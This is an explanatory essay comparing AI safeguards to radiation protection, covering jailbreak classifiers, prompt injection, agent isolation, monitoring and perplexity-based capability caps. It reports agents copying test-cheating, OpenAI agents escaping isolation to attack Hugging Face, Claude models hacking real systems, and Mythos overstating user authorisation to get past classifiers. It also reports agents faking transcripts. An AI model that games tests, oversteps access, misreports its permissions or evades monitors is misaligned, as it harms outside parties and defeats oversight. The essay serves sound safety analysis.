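A turn limit is also a crude way to limit exposure, like limiting a worker's hours without knowing the dose rate. Fifteen turns about a spreadsheet count the same as fifteen turns about suicide. A developer could instead use a classifier or the model itself to end conversations based on their content. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day of Sterna's experiment, though Anthropic had introduced that ability to protect the model, not the user.

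### Agents that work for days

Bing's users mostly wanted quick answers, so Microsoft could impose a short limit with little disruption. Agents now work for hours, days or even weeks, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The sessions that Ding and colleagues collected averaged 214 user messages, and the one in their main experiment had 1,242. Bing's 30-turn limit would have split that session into 42, and the agent would have had to find its place in the code again each time.

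In Ding's experiments, agents also specified their next action more accurately when they had the real record of the task, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the record came from a different task.

When a session gets too long for the model to process, coding agents already replace much of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions and found that the summaries kept the work going but did not restore the model's original character, since drift changed by an average of only 0.03 points.

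A short reminder of about 78 tokens worked much better. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without personal preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted answer. This brought nearly all the models close to the top of the scale. But on other formatting tasks, a similar exchange that left out the reminder of the model's identity worked just as well, so the reminder may only have prompted the model to follow instructions more closely. It might not also restore a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

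Another option is to hand the work to a new instance of the model, which starts with only a note describing the job and its current state. This removes more of the old conversation than a summary made within the session does, but the note has to include every instruction that still matters. It can also pass on mistakes made by the previous instance or by other agents.

Developers can also train models to cope with longer sessions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer without shortening the runs.

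### When memory survives the reset

A reset works only if the old material stays out of the new session. Many chatbots now have persistent memory, which saves information from one conversation for later ones. If the saved notes include a user's delusion or a model's claim to be conscious, the new session starts with some of the exposure that the reset should have removed. Compaction and fresh instances have the same weakness if the model can look up the old notes.

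Some users deliberately bring material from old conversations into new ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who devised rituals and coded messages to carry the memory of "their" chatbot into new sessions and check that it was still the same chatbot.

Clearing everything is also risky, because a request that looks harmless in a new session may be alarming given what the user wrote the day before. OpenAI therefore introduced safety summaries, which it describes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In rare high-risk cases, a specially trained model writes a short factual note about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations for a limited time, and only for serious safety concerns.

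In OpenAI's tests of risks spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after, so these figures don't show how often the model still failed. The notes carried over from earlier conversations resemble a radiation worker's dose record, which shows the next employer the worker's dose from the last job, but they record the user's warning signs instead of the model's exposure.

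There is much less evidence on memory than on the length of single conversations. Moore and colleagues did not include memory systems in their tests. When they ran GPT-4o again on the saved conversations, it showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3 per cent of replies, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original chats. They had selected those chats for their harmful replies, which would explain at least some of the difference. But they suspect that memory and other features of the original product contributed too. If so, their tests understate the risk to people who use chatbots with memory.

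## Classifiers that block hazardous requests

An input classifier shields a model from hazardous requests, while a turn limit shortens the model's exposure. An output classifier checks the model's replies to protect people outside the system, as lead around a caesium source protects people nearby.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row, and could reliably get them only with a universal jailbreak.

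*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's defence, which begins with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes examples of both allowed and prohibited questions and answers. Anthropic translates, rewords and disguises these examples so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. It then trains two other language models on them, one to classify what the user sends and one to monitor the main model's reply. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the full reply will be harmful, and it can stop the reply partway. To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the rules and generates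 new examples.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, none with answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best participant got answers to six. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the automatic grading, so the answers were probably less useful than their scores suggested.

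But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to impose on its customers. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper, less sensitive version for chemical weapons and tested it on a large set of generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

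The results of the two tests cannot be combined, because skilled people attacked a system that was too strict to sell, while the usable system was tested only with automated attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that one participant in a later public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made two main changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. First, they used an exchange classifier, which checks each reply together with the request that led to it, because some replies look harmless on their own. Second, they added a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model already produces that activity when it writes its reply.

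In the final version, the probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a full classifier. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to block the reply. The table compares the systems. A "serious hole" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the usual detail.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious holes found | Ordinary traffic refused |
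|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in protection is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none by luck. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

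### One model, two shields

In spring 2026 Anthropic considered its strongest model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable, and the restricted one, Claude Mythos, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair this way, which it released on 9 November.

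Fable's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Weaker models answer these requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Classifiers block hazardous requests but leave the model's ability intact. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, its report on tests before release, records that with safeguards off the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98 per cent) on flaws in the Firefox browser. Some of the browser's defences were missing in those trials. Anthropic also judged that version 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological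 weapon.

Fable's safeguards greatly reduce the hacking help an ordinary user gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5 describes a test that divides an attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into 16 measurable steps. Mythos 5 completed 10.75 on average and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so a user who doesn't get past them is left with roughly Opus 4.8's ability, about half that of Mythos 5 on this test. But the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the stronger model had often done some of the work by then. Moonshot's filter lowered Kimi's score on a different hacking test by only about a tenth.

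### Keeping users at a distance

Organisations that need the full ability can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Vetted users have less shielding and work closer to the hazard than everyone else. Customers of Claude Security are in between, because the product uses Mythos to scan their code and suggest repairs without letting them direct the model freely. They benefit from the ability at a distance, much as a technician handles a radioactive source with a remote manipulator.

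This kind of distance depends on knowing who the user is. A criminal who steals a vetted employee's account gets all of that employee's access. Anthropic had a related problem in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

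### How thick to make the shield

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that Fable passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Early figures show about 55 per cent fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, roughly half of 5.1's blocks inconvenienced people without adding protection.

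Anthropic can count the blocks, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's price per person-rem for deciding when the margin is wide enough.

### When barriers multiply

Suppose that two barriers each let through one attempt in ten. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect one attempt in a hundred to pass both. The correct sum is:

share passing both = share passing the first × share of those that also pass the second

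If two barriers each let through one attempt in ten, one in a hundred gets past both only if the barriers fail independently, meaning that an attempt that beats the first is no more likely than any other to beat the second. If half the attempts that beat the first also beat the second, one in twenty gets past both. If both barriers miss the same attempts, one in ten still gets through.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer of defence by replaying a sample of prompts from the first bounty. Against a model protected only by its refusal training, 14 per cent of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of what the input classifier missed. That is useful, but we can't tell whether the two classifiers failed independently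 without knowing how much the output classifier would have stopped on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a classifier than two classifiers agreed with each other, although all of them were trained on similar examples. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, even though two classifiers use more computing.

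### Attackers who search

Lead weakens gamma rays by physical law. A photon that gets through does nothing to help the next one, and no photon looks for a crack. Attackers see which attempts fail and change the next one accordingly. Even one who learned nothing, and had a 1 per cent chance each time, would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts:

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

An attacker who finds a vulnerability can reuse and share it, so later requests might get through almost every time. The rate of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts reflects how hard it was to find, but is a poor measure of how much harm it could later allow. The person who found it needed 30 hours.

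The same reasoning explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. If a weapon requires detailed answers to ten questions, and an attacker has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting each one, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that even an imperfect classifier could greatly reduce the help available for long projects. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are no longer independent, because whatever works on one question works on the rest.

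### Why a leaky shield can still help

Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make jailbreaks difficult, detect them and repair the damage quickly.

Some jailbreaks that work also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues made it answer under the conditions that two known attacks impose, it got 32 and 49 per cent right. Such a model would be a poor guide for a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer. But the gap between the two figures suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

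Monitoring limits the number of attempts. According to Mowshowitz, Fable's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which gives the company time to look for patterns of misuse. If Anthropic closed every account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would succeed on fewer than one account in ten, and would need about seven accounts for an even chance. But the rule works only if honest users rarely get blocked. With a wide safety margin, the rule would also shut out programmers doing routine work.

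The June suspension is the best example of repair. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Even so, within about two and a half weeks it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

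An AI company can update a classifier for all its users at once, which no nuclear plant could do for every radiation shield in the country. But a fix for one method of evading the classifier gives little assurance that it will block the next. An update also cannot recall an answer that somebody has already copied, so it helps most against projects that need the model for weeks.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a common scale for deciding which jailbreaks are urgent to fix. It would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon case was minor by that standard, because other models already offered almost everything the attacker gained.

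### Where the shield does not reach

A thief who copied Fable's weights could run the model without classifiers, as users of open-weight models can, and would in effect have Mythos. If the stolen model had instead been trained on filtered data, the thief would get only the capabilities that remained after filtering. A developer that relies on classifiers must therefore protect the weights for as long as the model remains dangerous.

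Classifiers for weapons and hacking also look for hazardous subjects, but harm can begin without one. Hostile instructions hidden in a web page may concern only a password. A model can also do a harmless task in a harmful way. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its task rather than pursue an aim of its own.

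An output classifier might still catch a model that started writing an exploit unprompted, because the code would look the same as if a user had asked for it. It is much less likely to catch a false claim of permission, which contains no dangerous knowledge. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection.

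## Keeping agents apart from hazardous content and from each other

Developers can arrange an agent's work so that hazardous material never reaches it, or so that the agent can do little harm if it does, instead of relying on a classifier to catch the material. This separation is the AI equivalent of distance. It matters most for agents because they read web pages, emails and one another's work, and then act on what they read.

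### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent will read. A model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a stranger's email for a request from its user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes this as an unsolved weakness of all language models. In its example, a spam email contains instructions for an assistant that manages the user's inbox to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker.

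The attack works only if the agent can read untrustworthy content, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. Meta's rule allows an agent any two of these three abilities in one session. A job that requires all three needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

| What the agent can do | What the developer restricts | Meta's example |
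|---|---|---|
| Read untrusted content and private data | Actions and communication | A travel assistant that asks before every booking or payment |
| Read untrusted content and act outside | Private data | A research assistant that browses in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Use private data and act outside | Untrusted content | A company's coding agent that reads only material from approved authors |

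Each pair limits what the agent can do for the user. The inbox assistant would have to ignore mail from strangers, lose access to old messages, or wait for approval before writing to anyone new. An agent can switch pairs partway through a session. For instance, it could research on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's systems. But Meta accepts that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as background jobs where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. It also warns that people may approve requests without reading them.

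Moving back from a radiation source only reduces the dose, and a similar reduction in the hostile emails an agent reads may not protect it, because a single one may be enough for an attack. Meta's rule therefore lets the agent read any number of them and removes something else the attack needs, such as access to private data. This protects the user's secrets better than it protects outsiders, since an agent without that access could still send spam.

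### Cheating among teammates

A rule against untrusted content would normally let an agent read its teammates' work, but that work can be hazardous too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models, fixing the methods and predictions in advance. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code tailored to the test, and to stop and report any task they could not complete properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

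When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that difference could come from the problems, since one that tempts an agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file and varied their number:

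| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For GPT-4.1, seeing one cheat raised the cheating rate by 77 percentage points, and seeing two more raised it by only another 8. Removing two cheats out of three would therefore reduce cheating very little. Luna cheated 44 per cent of the time with no cheats in view, far above the 7 per cent for agents working alone, probably because its instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told lone agents the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated.

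The agents may have taken acceptance as permission or just needed a working method, and there is evidence for both. They copied the same cheat less often when the file marked it as rejected, which suggests that they had treated acceptance as permission. But most still copied it, so the need for a method may also have played a part. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated. It is hard to know how much seeing the cheats contributed, because 33 per cent of agents in the first team experiment had cheated before seeing any teammate's work.

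The results also depend heavily on the model. Luna accounts for four-fifths of the agents in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. But earlier research that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

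### Closer to infection than to radiation

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds.

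An agent that copies a cheat creates another copy for its neighbours to see, much as an infected person can infect others. By contrast, a radiographer who receives a dose of X-rays does not expose anyone else. People in Goiânia did pass caesium to one another, but the total amount of caesium never grew.

Whether an infection grows depends on how many new cases each case causes. If each neighbour of a cheater had a 44 per cent chance of copying it, the average would be:

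six neighbours: 6 × 0.44 ≈ 2.6 new cheaters

two neighbours: 2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.9 new cheaters

Cheating spreads if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Showing each agent the work of two others instead of six might therefore cut cheating by much more than two-thirds. This is only an illustration, because some agents in the 44 per cent had seen several cheats, and Vaid did not vary the number of neighbours. The restriction would also hide most of the good work that sharing is meant to spread.

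Some of the cheating did not start with the planted agent. Its six neighbours were only about 3 per cent of the agents free to cheat, too few to explain the 11 per cent that cheated in the first round. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. The spread also depended on the task, as no agents cheated in the networks that worked on a different problem.

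### What slowed the spread

Warnings from honest agents helped most. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one gave a warning. One message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12 per cent with warnings, compared with 30 per cent without them.

When the file already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. An honest agent's note made almost no difference when it was in the file rather than in the chat. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat is never marked as accepted.

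None of these measures increased the distance between agents, and some required them to communicate. Vaid did not test the simplest form of separation, deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file.

Replacing exposed agents with fresh ones looks promising. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not. Replacing the agent therefore removed most of the effect, but cheating learned in training persists in every copy.

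### When nobody is responsible

Too much separation can also make a team less safe. In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders that could not message one another. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect program that treated only 27 of them would cost too much:

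(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams gave more weight to cost than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, a team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a model's behaviour on one task did not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

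Transcripts showed that coders on the sepsis task kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for about 84 per cent of the gap. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither letting the coders talk in a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The best remedy was having the manager write a safety document at the start and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams to roughly the level of a single agent in most cases, though with one model it closed only part of the gap on the news task.

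Their agents were all Claude models, while Vaid's were mostly from OpenAI, so the two sets of results may be hard to combine. Still, they suggest that how much contact agents have matters less than what they pass to each other and whether any agent has authority to correct mistakes. A safety lead might have reversed a cheat that Vaid's teams had accepted, but neither study tested that.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

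In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what about 1,200 of them did. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two of its staff members and a researcher from another organisation examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

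The agents were meant to be fully isolated from one another, but they shared access to an internal service. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in the service and began leaving messages there. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

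Twelve hundred agents can form about 720,000 pairs. Perfect isolation would connect none of them, but one overlooked service made every pair possible.

As in Vaid's experiments, an impossible task gave agents a reason to cheat, and they learned how from a shared record. But these agents also pooled their work and achieved things none could have done alone. One became the coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead had similar influence over a team but used it to look for harm.

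METR could not examine everything. AI agents, which were often unreliable, read most of the material for it, and OpenAI set the dates METR could cover.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described a different failure of separation. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

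Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it identified its surroundings as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Meta's rule allows an agent to read untrusted content and act on the outside world as long as it has no access to private data. Mythos 5 could do both once it was online, and it then obtained access to private data.

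The false assurance in the instructions may have made matters worse, but Anthropic doesn't think it fully explains what happened. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked.

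In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Good isolation would not have helped in this case.

### The disconnected interlock

Industrial radiographers X-ray metal to find hidden flaws, often in a shielded room with an interlock, a switch that cuts off the X-rays if anyone opens the door. RELIR's *Industrial radiography*, from a European collection of radiation incidents, describes a British case in which the interlock was not working and nobody in the room knew.

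An employee wanted to test some portable warning lights while two radiographers were on a break. His method disconnected the room's interlock, warning sound and lights but left the X-ray machine able to run. The radiographers had left the key in the control panel, against the rules. He didn't see them come back, and he switched on the beam while one of them had his fingers over the opening.

In about two seconds, the man's fingers received roughly 23 sieverts, 46 times the British yearly limit for hands. He needed surgery and was left with numb fingers. UnionLine's *Firm fined £30,000 after worker suffered radiation burns* (2014) identifies the employer as Mistras ETS in Hartlepool and dates the accident to September 2012.

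The injury could have been much worse, because every further second in the beam would have added more than 11 sieverts. A separate detector, installed for work with gamma rays, lit a warning sign, and both men left at once. The detector worked because it measured the radiation directly and was not connected to the system that the employee had disabled.

All these failures happened during tests. In Hartlepool, testing one safety device disabled several others. Anthropic's models ran without their usual cybersecurity classifiers, as is standard when measuring hacking ability, so the tests depended much more on isolation. RELIR advises against disconnecting a safety system unless something else gives the same protection. An AI developer that switches off classifiers for a test would need stronger isolation to follow that advice.

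OpenAI's agents found the shared service while looking for a way around their tasks. X-rays don't search for gaps in shielding, so a small gap in the agents' isolation was more dangerous than the same gap would be in a radiography room.

### A dosimeter and an alarm for agents

A dosimeter records how much radiation a worker has received, and an alarm warns the worker in time to leave. The closest equivalents for an agent are the transcript of what it read and did, and a monitor that can stop it while it works.

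Transcripts are harder to read than dosimeters, which give one number for each worker. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not find a fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

They are also easier to falsify. Agents had successfully faked passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though all the faking it saw was on a small scale. IAEA's *Lessons Learned from Accidents in Industrial Radiography* (1998) describes a human case, in which a radiographer took off his dosimeter to hide a dose he thought he had received. A developer can make it harder for an agent to falsify its record by keeping a second record of its connections on a system that it cannot reach.

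An alarm should also respond to what an agent does, regardless of what the agent says about it. Anthropic tested the incidents on a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. The classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A test that is supposed to be offline could use an even simpler alarm that goes off at any outside connection, since any such connection is a fault whatever the agent intended.

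An alarm that stays silent is evidence of safety only if it works. RELIR's *Gamma NDT overexposure from non-retracted source* describes another British case, in which a radiographer checked a room with a meter whose battery was flat. The meter showed nothing, so he went in and received 43 millisieverts. Before each test, an AI developer could try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails and sets off the alarm.

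Since cheating can spread between agents, a developer would also want to know which agents had read an example of cheating, so that it could replace them with fresh ones. Unlike a radiation worker's dose record, an agent's record would need to list every agent whose work it had read and every agent that had read its work.

Safety equipment protects people only if they use it. In December 2020, a gamma source at a Mistras Group site in Hartlepool failed to return to its shielded container, and a radiographer received a radiation dose above the legal limit. According to HSE's *Company fined after worker exposed to radiation*, the company had supplied dosimeters with alarms, but the radiographer wasn't using one.

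## Proposals to cap capability itself

Filters, turn limits, classifiers and sandboxes leave developers free to build the most capable models they can. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting capability as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability.

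The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI lost real competitive ground when it paused training of its strongest models in September. But they did not propose a level for the first limit, an inspector or a penalty, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

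### Perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that it gives the four tokens that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the perplexity is:

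64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

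Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.732.

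*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that new transformative abilities will appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so companies would have to agree very soon for a limit at that level to matter.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, though it predicts the word no better. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, OpenAI staff said that adjusting for this is not difficult. One way would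 be to measure uncertainty per character instead of per token.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he offered to work with other companies on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

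The first is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
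|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A perplexity cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2's perplexity was hardly better than GPT-4's, although almost three years separated them. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of the progress of those years while exceeding the limit only slightly.

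Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's measured perplexity without making the model less useful. They might change how training winds down, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because one token with zero probability makes the probability of the whole text zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

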